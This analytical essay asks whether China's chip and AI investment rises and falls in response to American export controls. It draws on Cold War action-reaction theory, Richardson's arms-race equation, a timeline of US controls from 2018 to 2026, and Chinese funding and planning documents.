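# How China has responded to American AI and chip policy, and whether its effort rises and falls with Washington's moves

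## What an action-reaction dynamic is and how China's conduct can test for one

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a matter of national power. Since 2018, Washington has restricted China's access to the advanced chips that AI systems run on and the machines that make them. Over the same period, Beijing has invested heavily in its own chip industry, pressed Chinese firms to stop depending on American products, and begun to restrict exports of minerals that foreign industries need. Much writing about this rivalry assumes that China's measures are responses to Washington's.

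Whether that is true affects whether we should expect China to do less if the United States slowed or stopped something it was doing in AI, for instance by lifting a chip control or deciding against a crash government programme.

People who argue about AI policy often assume, without noticing, an answer to whether China's effort depends on America's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. On that view, American restraint helps to keep China restrained. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays they criticise, wanted the United States to compete fiercely, because a healthy lead would give it time to work on safety. That plan works only if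 Chinese effort stays roughly where it is while American effort rises. If China matches every increase, both countries go faster and the lead does not grow.

The disagreement is about whether the United States and China are in an action-reaction dynamic. In such a dynamic, each rival sets its effort in response to the other's, so when one raises or lowers its effort, the other does too.

### A Cold War idea and its critics

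Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, made the phrase "action-reaction" famous in a speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. Although he was announcing a $5 billion missile defense against China, he devoted nearly three-quarters of the speech to the Soviet Union and the nuclear balance, as Gwertzman (1967) reported in *U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls*. A heavier system against Soviet missiles would have cost about $40 billion, and McNamara thought it would provide no real security.

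McNamara's reasoning started from how military planners deal with uncertainty. A country that wants to deter an attack must be able to destroy the attacker even after absorbing the first blow, and it cannot be sure what the other side has or intends. So it plans for a "worst plausible case", as McNamara put it in *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), and buys enough weapons to cope with that. If one side builds a defence, the other side's planners assume that it works and add warheads until they can get through it again. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he predicted that the Soviets would respond this way, expanding their offensive forces until they had cancelled out the American advantage. He also held that even actions nobody had yet taken, if they were realistically possible, "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side".

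In December 1962 McNamara had himself advised President Kennedy to take any reasonable estimate of the nuclear forces required and buy double, according to a transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). George Rathjens, an MIT professor and former defense official, developed McNamara's action-reaction argument in 1969 in Scientific American's *The Dynamics of the Arms Race*. Rathjens thought that reactions were often premature or exaggerated, and that the way to break the chain was to reduce each side's uncertainty about the other. When McNamara put his case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, Kosygin showed no interest and replied that missile defence was not provocative.

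Strong doubts about the action-reaction theory emerged in 1974, when the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter questioned whether there was an arms race at all in two essays for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. He found that American intelligence had tended to underestimate how many missiles the Soviets would deploy, which counts against a theory that relies on exaggerated fears. The American stock of strategic weapons had also been falling. In his 1975 essay "Questions About the Arms Race: Who's Racing Whom?", the political scientist Graham Allison looked for the causes of weapons programmes in each country's bureaucracies, such as a navy that wants submarines whether or not the enemy has just built some.

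Harold Brown, another defense secretary, made the sceptical case to the House Budget Committee in 1979, in a line that people still repeat. He said Soviet spending had shown no response to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, collect a good deal of the evidence behind that line. American defence spending fell by 38 percent in real terms between 1968 and 1978 while the Soviet Union greatly expanded its nuclear forces. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 1968 was the height of the Vietnam War and much of the cut came from the war ending, which gave Moscow little reason to see nuclear restraint. The study also makes a case against critics of American nuclear modernisation, and it relies on interviews with former officials, many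 of whom already disliked the action-reaction idea.

Some of its evidence is more nuanced than its thesis. A 1995 study for the Pentagon found that the Soviets responded to American advances in quality, but that the quantity they built came mainly from a defence industry that needed steady production. The Soviets could also move in the opposite direction from the Americans. Better American air defences in the 1950s and early 1960s may have led them to invest less in bombers. When McNamara stopped at 1,000 silos for Minuteman missiles, he gave Soviet planners a fixed number of targets to design against, which, according to one former official, encouraged them to build.

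The debate over Wohlstetter's essays continued in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), where Gregory Jones, who had worked with Wohlstetter, defended them as neutral data. Paul S. Warnke, the grandson of Wohlstetter's main opponent, replied that Wohlstetter had counted missiles but left out multiple warheads, in which the United States was well ahead. Whether there appeared to be a race therefore depended on whether one counted missiles or warheads. Any claim about Chinese "effort" likewise depends on what is measured, which could be state money, chips produced, engineers trained or models released.

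### One side of the race as an equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist, had put the idea into mathematics between the world wars. For one side of a rivalry the equation is:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is the country's own effort, in this case China's, and y is the rival's effort, in this case America's. The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the speed at which China's effort is changing. Three terms determine it:

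- ky is the reaction to the rival. The larger k is, the more each unit of American effort adds to China's. A negative k would describe discouragement, as with the Soviet bombers.
- ax is the drag of cost. The more a country already spends, the harder it is to spend more, so this term pulls effort down.
- g is everything the country would want anyway. Richardson thought of it mainly as grievance; for China and AI, ambition is closer. It does not depend on the rival.

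Richardson gave the rival an equation of the same form, and if the two reaction terms are strong enough compared with the two drags, both efforts climb without limit. One side is enough for the present purpose. Hold American effort fixed, and China's effort moves until the pushes and the drag balance. At that point dx/dt is zero, and a line of algebra gives the level at which effort settles:

x = (ky + g)/a

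Two invented countries, both with a = 1, face a rival whose effort is y = 100. The first is driven mostly by its own ambition, with k = 0.2 and g = 80, and settles at 0.2 × 100 + 80 = 100. The second is driven mostly by the rival, with k = 0.8 and g = 20, and settles at 0.8 × 100 + 20 = 100, so the two look the same from outside.

If the rival then halves its effort to 50, the first country drops to 10 + 80 = 90 and the second to 40 + 20 = 60. American restraint would be nearly useless against the first country and very effective against the second.

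A high level of Chinese effort cannot by itself show whether China is reacting to the United States or would have made the same effort anyway. Commentators who cite the billions Beijing has spent on chips as proof of either are mistaken. The only way to tell is to see whether China's effort changes when American behaviour changes.

Even then, it can take time to tell the two countries apart, because the coefficient a also sets how fast effort adjusts. If all three of the second country's coefficients are divided by five (a = 0.2, k = 0.16, g = 4), its effort still settles at 100 before the rival's cut and at 60 after it, but five times more slowly. One year after the cut, its effort is about 93, while that of the first country, which hardly reacts, is about 94. Chip factories take years to build, so there is a real risk of mistaking a slow reaction for a weak one when a policy lasts only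 a few months.

In principle, a statistician could estimate k, a and g from a long run of yearly figures. Political scientists tried this for decades, and Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, reviewed the difficulties that typically came up. One is that two budgets that both rise for domestic reasons will look as though each is driving the other. A good fit also doesn't establish the cause. Lowe and Alcock (1969), in *The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process*, replaced arms spending with casualties and found that the equations described the escalation in Vietnam, but their broader hypothesis, that an undeclared war escalates in a less calculated way than a declared one, failed. For China, there are only about eight years of American moves and no agreed yearly measure of effort on either side, so the workable method is the cruder one of going through the episodes one by one.

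### The ratchet

The equation assumes that a country reacts as strongly when its rival eases as when its rival escalates, but there is no reason why it should. A ratchet is a response that rises when the rival escalates but falls less, or not at all, when the rival eases. In Richardson's terms, k is larger when the rival escalates than when it eases, and in a pure ratchet k is zero when the rival eases.

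In another invented example, a country starts at an effort of 100 with a = 1. It reacts to a rival's increases with k = 0.8 and to the rival's decreases with k = 0.2. When the rival goes from 100 to 150, the country climbs to 140. When the rival returns to 100, the country comes down only to 130, which is 30 points above where it started.

There are ordinary reasons to expect China's effort to continue after Washington lifts a restriction. A firm that has spent two years learning to use a Chinese substitute keeps that knowledge, and officials who have seen a supplier cut them off once will plan for the next time. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a possible case from 2025. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software, and Beijing moved funding to Chinese suppliers. Washington lifted the restriction within weeks, but Beijing's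 urgency persisted.

Under a ratchet, the United States would still keep Chinese effort lower than it would otherwise have been by declining to make a new move, but it would achieve little by withdrawing an old one. Advocates of American restraint tend to treat these as the same policy.

### Four tests

Four tests can separate these possibilities, at least roughly. They concern timing, size against trend, fit and reversal, and each of them can mislead.

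One test is whether the Chinese response came after the American move. A Chinese programme that predates an American control cannot be a reaction to it, unless China expected the control. The programme's relevant date is when the government decided on it, which may be much earlier than the spending. Trachtenberg and colleagues make this point about weapons, which governments plan years or even decades before buying them, and the same is true of state plans for industry. McNamara held that governments also react to actions they merely expect, and if he was right, a true reaction can come before the move. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes a small example, in which word of a rule gets out while American officials are still writing it, and Chinese firms may stockpile chips and tools before it takes effect.

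One test is whether China's chip effort has grown more under American controls than its earlier path implied. China issued a national chip policy in 2014, four years before the current run of controls began, with the goal of a world-leading industry by 2030. Some of the growth since 2018 would therefore have happened anyway. Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls, so the baseline is always an estimate, and people on both sides of the argument can pick one that suits them.

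One test is fit, or whether China's response addresses what the American move threatened. If Washington cuts off chip-design software and Beijing pays Chinese firms to write their own, the fit is close. If Beijing funds shipyards instead, the spending probably has another cause. Cold War analysts noticed an in-between case, in which a country copied its rival's new weapon rather than trying to counter it. Copying is also a reaction, but it reflects a wish to have what the rival has more than a need to repair a loss.

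The *reversal* test is whether China's response fell when the American move ended. This is the closest real-world equivalent to halving y, and it bears most directly on what American restraint would achieve. A fall is strong evidence of reaction, but the absence of one is harder to interpret. China might have large ambitions of its own, its effort might work like a ratchet, it might react but adjust slowly, or Beijing might not have believed the change would last. A government that expects a control to return next year has little reason to dismantle what it built while the control was in force.

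The results have to be read together. A response that passes on timing, size and fit but fails on reversal looks like a ratchet, provided the easing lasted long enough to matter. If it passes on timing alone, the most likely explanation is that Beijing already had the plan and used the American move as an occasion to act on it.

### Denial, demonstration and declaration

"American pressure" covers actions that have little in common, and China could react strongly to one sort and hardly at all to another.

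Export controls deny China something it was buying. In Richardson's equation, they raise y, but they also raise the drag, a, because they make AI more expensive for China to build. Controls can therefore increase Chinese spending on chips while holding back Chinese AI. We would expect a country replacing a lost supply to spend more on chips after a control, so the extra spending does not show that it has decided to race.

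A demonstration can prompt a Chinese response without taking anything from China. When the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, it showed what was possible and that hundreds of millions of people might want it. Any Chinese response would be imitation. The reversal test can't be used here because the United States can't undo the release and could only slow the next demonstration.

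China may also react to American declarations. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all or nearly all mental tasks. The recommendation was not binding and provided no funding. Beijing might ignore it, respond with a declaration of its own, or take it as a forecast and start preparing. Rendall and colleagues' fear that a race will begin because Americans keep announcing one is largely about declarations.

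Treating China's responses to denial and to demonstration as the same thing leads to bad inferences. Evidence that chip controls sped up Chinese chipmaking shows how China responds to being denied technology. It is little help in predicting whether Chinese AI laboratories would slow down if American ones did, because that depends mostly on how they respond to what American laboratories demonstrate.

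### How American export controls work

Most American moves have sought to deny China technology through export controls, which require a government licence before anyone may sell listed goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It keeps a list of items with both civilian and military uses, and whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item and the destination. For the most sensitive sales to China, BIS refuses licences by default.

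BIS can also restrict sales to specific buyers through its Entity List, which names foreign organisations it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to sell them listed items, and BIS usually refuses it. CSIS counts an average of 10 Chinese companies added per year from 2014 to 2018, 50 per year from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. The later figures somewhat overstate the pressure on Chinese technology, because BIS added many of those companies for helping Russia evade controls.

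American rules would have limited force if they covered only exports from the United States, since most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and South Korea. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends American licensing to goods that foreign companies make abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does.

US export controls have gaps. A listing covers only the units it names, so after Huawei, China's largest telecoms-equipment maker, sold its phone brand Honor to a state-backed consortium in November 2020, Honor resumed buying from American suppliers. Changxin, a leading Chinese memory-chip maker, was still not listed in September 2025. For the four tests, this means that when and how severely a control affected Chinese firms can differ from its date and severity on paper.

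The rules that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 changed the scale of the effort. Earlier controls had mostly singled out companies; these applied to the whole country, and they covered several things at once:

- AI chips. Sellers needed a licence for chips that combined very high processing power with very fast links to other chips, at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This caught the A100 and H100, the best products of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market.
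- Supercomputers. The rules restricted a wider range of chips and parts if the buyer meant to use them in a Chinese supercomputer.
- Chipmaking equipment. Suppliers needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the computing, the line lay at the 16- and 14-nanometre generations and anything newer; there were matching lines for the two main kinds of memory.
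- People. American citizens and residents could no longer support advanced chip production in China without a licence.

Nvidia first responded by cutting its chips' link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS closed that loophole a year later by measuring processing power and processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20.

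The sequence below draws on the Congressional Research Service for the controls up to September 2025 and on CSIS for the truce that followed. It also includes the main demonstration and declaration.

| Date | American move | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Commerce bans sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms-equipment maker, and lifts the ban in July | Denial, then easing |
| May 2019 | BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List | Denial |
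| May 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips for Huawei | Denial |
| December 2020 | BIS lists SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker | Denial |
| October 2022 | BIS controls AI chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China | Denial |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Demonstration |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip thresholds and catches the A800 and H800 | Denial |
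| November 2024 | A congressional commission recommends a Manhattan Project for AGI | Declaration |
| December 2024 | BIS controls high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and lists 140 Chinese entities | Denial |
| January 2025 | BIS issues a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, which it drops in May | Denial, then easing |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Denial |
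| May 2025 | BIS restricts chip-design software and relents in July | Denial, then easing |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds | Easing |
| September 2025 | BIS extends the Entity List to subsidiaries, then suspends the rule for a year | Denial, then easing |
| December 2025 | Washington agrees to sales of the stronger H200, with conditions | Easing |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Denial |

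Two features of this sequence make the tests harder to apply. The October 2022 controls and ChatGPT arrived less than eight weeks apart, so timing alone cannot show which of them prompted a Chinese action in 2023, and the judgment has to rest mainly on how well the action fits one or the other. The easings are also concentrated in 2025, and several of them reversed controls that had lasted only weeks or months, which is long enough to see whether a ministry changes its instructions to firms but too short to see whether a country builds fewer factories.

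## State plans and money for chips before and after the American bans

Chip spending has the longest record of any Chinese activity that American policy might have changed. Beijing was planning and funding a chip industry well before Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, so we can see roughly where the effort was heading and check whether it later changed course.

### Twelve years of plans

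China has long wanted its own chips. VerWey (2019), in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, puts the start of the industry somewhere between 1956 and 1965, depending on how one defines the technology. The current line of policy is more recent. In February 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, put "indigenous innovation" at the centre of science policy in *The National Medium- and Long-Term Program for Science and Technology Development (2006-2020)*. By this it meant original research, new combinations of existing technology, and the absorption and improvement of technology bought abroad. It wanted China's dependence on imported technology to fall to 30 percent or less by 2020 and government buyers to favour Chinese innovations. Xinhua, the state news agency, presented the plan in *China maps out plan for science development* (2006) as the road to becoming a world power in science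 by the middle of the century. Cao, Suttmeier and Simon (2006), in *China's 15-year science and technology plan*, thought the government would still have to balance home-grown effort with engagement with the rest of the world.

The State Council's justification was that in areas critical to the economy and to security, "core technologies cannot be purchased". Xi Jinping, who became China's leader in 2012, has said much the same in speeches since 2018, but the idea predates Donald Trump's presidency and was official doctrine twelve years before the ZTE ban.

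The 2006 plan came before the recent American bans, so they can't be the origin of China's chip drive, but the drive could still have been a slower reaction to older, milder controls. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, describes those controls as a way of letting China advance while keeping a durable lead over it. A government subject to that policy might well conclude that it could not buy the best technology.

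In June 2014, China's State Council issued guidelines specifically for chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's New Semiconductor Policies* (2021), they set a goal for production in China to meet 70 percent of the country's demand by 2025. The government also created the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, to invest in chip companies.

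Made in China 2025, a broad industrial plan for ten sectors, followed in 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* treats it as a means of carrying out the 2006 plan. Glenn Tiffert's timeline of Chinese chip policy lists the 2015 plan's chip targets as 40 percent self-sufficiency by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. An accompanying roadmap called for Chinese products to largely replace imports in key industries by 2025. Replacing imports by a deadline was therefore state policy three years before the ZTE ban.

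The industry never came close to those targets. In 2020 the research firm IC Insights estimated that production in China supplied about 16 percent of the Chinese market, and thought the country might well miss its 70 percent target (Ding, 2020, *China 'Unlikely' to Reach Goal of 70% Self-Sufficiency in Chip Production*). Beijing had raised the goal in 2019, to 80 percent by 2030. The shortfall gave the government reason to spend more whatever Washington did, so the baseline for judging later spending is a rising trend.

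Officials' statements can also be a misleading measure of China's effort. Made in China 2025 caused such an outcry abroad that Chinese leaders stopped mentioning it in speeches, though Allen finds ample evidence that it stayed in force. Officials said less while the effort was growing, which is a reason to prefer budgets and rules as evidence where they exist.

### The ZTE ban

ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, had been selling equipment containing American chips to Iran, in breach of American sanctions. US authorities caught the company in March 2016. A year later it pleaded guilty, settled and paid a fine of $1.2 billion. Early in 2018 the authorities found that ZTE was breaking the terms of the settlement and had made false statements to them, which it admitted.

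In April 2018 the US government stopped ZTE from buying American-designed chips. International telecoms standards specify many American chip products, so ZTE couldn't buy substitutes elsewhere. Its production and sales stopped, and within months the company, which had been profitable and growing fast, was close to bankruptcy. Xi personally asked President Trump to step in, Trump did, and the Commerce Department lifted the ban in July.

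According to Allen, the Americans were punishing a repeat offender, and AI had little to do with it. To Beijing, the episode showed that a single order from an American agency could shut down one of China's largest technology companies. If this was a case of action and reaction, China was reacting more to what the move revealed about its own position than to Washington's aims.

Allen argues that the ban changed how China's leaders thought about chips. Part of the evidence is a series of 35 articles in *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry. According to The Register, the series ran from April to July 2018, starting in the month of the ban. Each article covered a "chokepoint", a foreign technology that China depended on and would struggle to replace. Seven concerned chips directly. One dealt with the high-speed optical chips for which ZTE relied completely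 on American and British suppliers. Ben Murphy, who studied the series for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it a notable exception to official vagueness on such matters. According to the newsletter The Asymmetric, the government also set up a national system for technology security, and its main science funding body launched an emergency project on the chokepoint problem.

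CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* explains that, according to the articles, Chinese companies had caused many of the dependencies themselves because they preferred to buy vital components from foreign suppliers they trusted rather than from untested Chinese ones. The state had wanted to replace foreign technology with Chinese technology since 2006, but for the next twelve years Chinese companies kept buying from abroad.

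Allen also relies on speeches. In November 2018 Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the standing committee of China's legislature that the country must avoid repeating the disaster of the ZTE ban and learn its lesson about importing core components, advanced general-purpose chips and basic software. That month Xi said that protectionism abroad was "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance". State media removed "self-reliance" from their foreign editions. By September 2020 Xi was comparing the need for technological independence with the programme that gave China nuclear weapons.

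This is weaker evidence than the articles. Allen concedes that some of Tan's argument fits with decades of Chinese industrial policy, and Xi's remark closely resembles the State Council's sentence from 2006. But the reason given had changed. Chips had been described as one of many things a developing economy should be good at, and now they were described as a matter of national security.

The policy that followed, the State Council's Document No. 8 on the chip and software industries, is better evidence. Issued in the summer of 2020, it exempted most Chinese chip companies from most import duties and from tax on profits, in some cases for ten years. The scholars Tai Ming Cheung, Barry Naughton and Eric Hagt read it as advocating practically unlimited support for chip projects and ordering local governments to do everything in their power. The document also refers to equipment that companies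 "must temporarily import".

The import tax breaks were designed to be temporary. According to the Congressional Research Service, they covered only goods that nobody could make in China, so once a Chinese firm learned to build a tool, chipmakers would lose the tax break for importing it. The new measures also responded to American rules by working around them. The same analysis found that they concentrated on kinds of foreign cooperation that Washington had not restricted, with more emphasis on open-source technology and the recruitment of foreign experts.

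With heavy state support, Chinese companies also began stockpiling chips and chipmaking equipment far beyond their current needs. Chip executives told Allen that they called such customers "non-market demand".

Of the four tests, the ZTE ban does well on timing and fit. On reversal, China's new urgency outlasted the ban, which Washington withdrew after three months, and that looks like a ratchet. But the easing was short, because Washington put Huawei on the Entity List ten months later. By then it had also sanctioned the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua and was fighting a trade war. Document No. 8 appeared two years after the ZTE ban and a few months after the May 2020 rule that cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips. The ZTE ban may have started the change of mind, but the later policy was a response to the whole series of events.

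### Three rounds of the Big Fund

The Big Fund gives the nearest thing to a regular series of figures. Fortune (2024) reported the size of all three phases:

| Phase | Year | Capital (billion yuan) | Increase | Main American moves since the previous phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 138.7 | | |
| Second | 2019 | 204.1 | 47% | ZTE ban; Huawei on the Entity List |
| Third | 2024 | 344 | 69% | Wider rule on chips for Huawei; SMIC on the Entity List; controls of October 2022 and October 2023 |

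The first phase of the fund, in 2014, came before the current run of American bans, and new phases have followed about every five years. A third phase around 2024 was therefore likely with or without the October 2022 controls. The second and third phases were each larger than the one before and came a year or two after American moves against Chinese technology, but that timing is weak evidence that Beijing was reacting. Better evidence would have to come from the size of the fund or what the money was for.

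How far the third phase exceeds the trend depends on how the trend is calculated. If Beijing had repeated the previous round's percentage increase without the controls, the third phase would have come to about 300 billion yuan, leaving an excess of 44 billion, or 13 percent of the actual fund. If it had instead added the same number of yuan as last time, about 65 billion, the excess would be roughly 75 billion, or 22 percent. If it had raised the same total as last time, the excess would be 140 billion, or 41 percent.

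The lowest of these figures seems the most reasonable starting point for October 2022, given how far China was behind its targets. It is too low as a measure of overall American influence, because the 47 percent rise between the first two phases already includes whatever Beijing added because of ZTE and Huawei. A baseline drawn from a single earlier growth rate also can't support firm conclusions.

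Even the excess may not be a response to export controls. The third phase is about as large as the $53 billion in incentives that the American CHIPS Act offered companies to make chips in the United States. Fortune notes that several other governments were also subsidising chips. Beijing may have been trying to match foreign subsidies, in which case it was reacting to American spending and would have done so even if Nvidia had remained free to sell China any of its chips.

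The investors were all arms of the state. The third phase has 19 of them, according to Caixin Global's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into 'Big Fund III' to Boost Chip Development* (2024). The Ministry of Finance holds the largest stake, and state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments make up much of the rest. China Construction Bank promised 21.5 billion yuan and has ten years to pay it in. If the other investors pay at the same pace, the fund's 344 billion yuan would come to about 34 billion a year.

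The Big Fund is only part of the state's support. Local governments set up 15 chip funds of their own, worth another $25 billion. In 2021 an American industry association estimated that direct and indirect subsidies came to more than $50 billion, while the Congressional Research Service estimated that the state was channelling about $150 billion into the industry. These estimates differ by a factor of three, so it is hard to conclude anything from a 13 percent change in one component.

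The purposes of the money changed more clearly than the amount. In its early years, state finance helped pay for takeovers of foreign companies and for foreign machines. In 2017, a state leasing company agreed to provide SMIC with $1.2 billion for imported chipmaking equipment. After the ZTE ban, Allen found, the government stopped pursuing the most profitable opportunities and directed its support at chokepoints and alternatives to American suppliers. The third phase continues that focus. This shift passes the fit test and is better evidence of a reaction than the spending totals.

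### The trillion yuan that did not arrive

The American controls of October 2022 were by far the harshest yet, so the months that followed are a good test of whether China simply matches American escalation. At first it seemed to. In December 2022 Reuters reported, in The Business Standard's *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms*, that Beijing was working on more than 1 trillion yuan of support over five years, mainly subsidies and tax credits. Most of the money would go to subsidizing Chinese firms' purchases of Chinese chipmaking equipment, at 20 percent of the price, and the plan would start in the first quarter of 2023, according to OODA Loop's *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms* (2022).

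In January 2023 Bloomberg reported that the plan was on pause. It had looked like a clear reaction to the American bans because it came within ten weeks of them and directly addressed the loss of foreign equipment. At 200 billion yuan a year, it would have been roughly six times the annual rate of the later third phase.

Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Beijing had never announced the package, so it did not have to explain the pause. But Allen's CSIS report suggests that the industry would have struggled to spend another trillion yuan well. Several of the Big Fund's top leaders were arrested on corruption charges in 2022. In the first eight months of that year, 3,470 Chinese chip companies closed, compared with 1,397 in all of 2020, and many of the bankruptcies involved fraud and waste. An American official told Allen that Chinese subsidies were already "past the limit of what the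 industry could productively absorb".

In Richardson's terms, this is the drag of cost. Beijing may have wanted to react strongly to October 2022 but found that the money would not buy much, in which case the reaction would look weak in the budget even if the motive was strong. Some of the response also cost little. Early in 2023 the Communist Party created a Central Commission for Science and Technology, and the Jamestown Foundation points to Chinese experts who had argued that the existing bodies coordinated too poorly to deal with chokepoints.

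Beijing was considering large subsidies again after the pause. In December 2025 officials were weighing a new package of 200 to 500 billion yuan, according to Financial Express' *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025), and Asianet Newsable reported that it would come on top of existing support. That same month, Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. So one large package stalled soon after the harshest American escalation, and another came under discussion while Washington was easing. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since both were only proposals, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if Beijing were simply reacting to Washington's moves.

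### Spending and planning in 2026

The new money of 2026 has come in smaller amounts and from more sources. Beijing has been calling for "patient capital", meaning investors who will wait years for a return, and state-owned firms have responded by setting up chip funds (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). China Life, a state-owned insurer, is putting 4.999 billion yuan into a 5 billion yuan chip fund (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*). In June, a group of chip companies launched a 3.91 billion yuan fund, which Cao (2026), in *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*, links to tightening American controls. The two funds together come to less than 3 percent of the Big Fund's third phase. The Big Fund has also become the third-largest shareholder in SMIC (Cao, 2026,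 *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

China's main statement of intent is its *15th Five-Year Plan*, which the legislature approved in March 2026 and which runs to 2030. The government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and five other fields, including machine tools and basic software. The chip tasks cover older and advanced production processes, equipment, materials, processors and memory, and a passage on AI adds high-performance AI chips and their software. These passages contain no budget or self-sufficiency target. The 80 percent figure that circulated in 2026 came from executives of SMIC and other companies, who proposed their own roadmap, according to Chinascope's *China Targets Raising Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency to 80 Percent*. The government wants research spending across the whole economy to grow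 by more than 7 percent a year, a minimum below the 9.1 percent growth it recorded for 2025.

Officials drafted the 14th Five-Year Plan before the October 2022 controls, so comparing it with the 15th should show what the controls changed. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society finds that the earlier plan treated chips as a development priority within a familiar programme of modernisation, while the new one is much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technology. In the same forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, against six in the previous one. That increase can't be attributed to the controls, because ChatGPT was also released between the two plans. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* also identifies the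 new plan's cautious promise to "explore development paths" as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document.

Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, sees the effect of the controls in China's policy on computing power. The government wants to pool computing power nationally, stop local officials from building wasteful data centres and move companies onto large shared clouds. She reads this as a country short of good chips trying to get more out of the ones it has. She adds that the state can do little more to speed up chip research, which is now an engineering problem. If she is right, the chip budget has become a poor measure of Beijing's reactions, because Beijing has reasons not to raise it much even when it feels threatened.

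Others see mostly continuity. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) traces the emphasis on indigenous innovation back to 2006. Researchers in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) noticed a new confidence. Five years earlier, Chinese policymakers had mainly worried about falling too far behind the United States.

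In September 2026 the industry ministry and the national planning agency followed up with a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing. Its list of priorities for strengthening the industry's foundations begins with "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits", and one analyst noted that its tasks now include "solving choke points", eight years after the newspaper series. The plan aims for the whole electronics sector to have revenue of more than 30 trillion yuan by 2030. People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) describes the plan alongside tighter American controls, including May 2026 guidance that extended licensing for advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates. It also puts China's 2025 chip sales at 1.73 trillion yuan, up 20 percent from the year before. The Big Fund's 34 billion yuan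 a year equals about 2 percent of those sales.

### Was China already going as fast as it could?

American analysts disagree about whether these plans and spending show that the controls made China put more effort into chips. The answer matters because a control that provokes no extra effort has a much smaller downside for the United States than one that does.

Allen thinks that by October 2022 American controls could provoke little further reaction from China. A senior American official told him that even before the controls, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven". On this view, the Biden administration could act freely because the United States was already suffering most of the harm from Chinese hostility to its suppliers. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, goes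 further. It argues that Xi's doctrine of self-reliance predates the controls and is not a response to American policy at all.

Kate Koren, Scott Kennedy, Phil Luck and Ilaria Mazzocco, writing for CSIS in 2026, accept that China had long wanted to reduce its dependence. They argue that controls, tariffs and investment barriers significantly sped up that effort, and that Chinese companies and research organisations invested in substitutes at an unprecedented pace. They also say the controls brought into line people in China who had not been fully committed to giving up American technology.

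The "eleven" remark is poor evidence. The official worked for the government that had imposed the controls, so he had a strong motive to believe they provoked nothing, and he was giving an impression rather than a measurement. The period "before October 7" also includes the four years after the ZTE ban, which by Allen's account turned chips from a desirable goal into an urgent one. His report is good evidence that the 2022 controls added little and equally good evidence that the 2018 ban added a lot, so it does not support the claim, for which some people cite it, that China does not react to American pressure.

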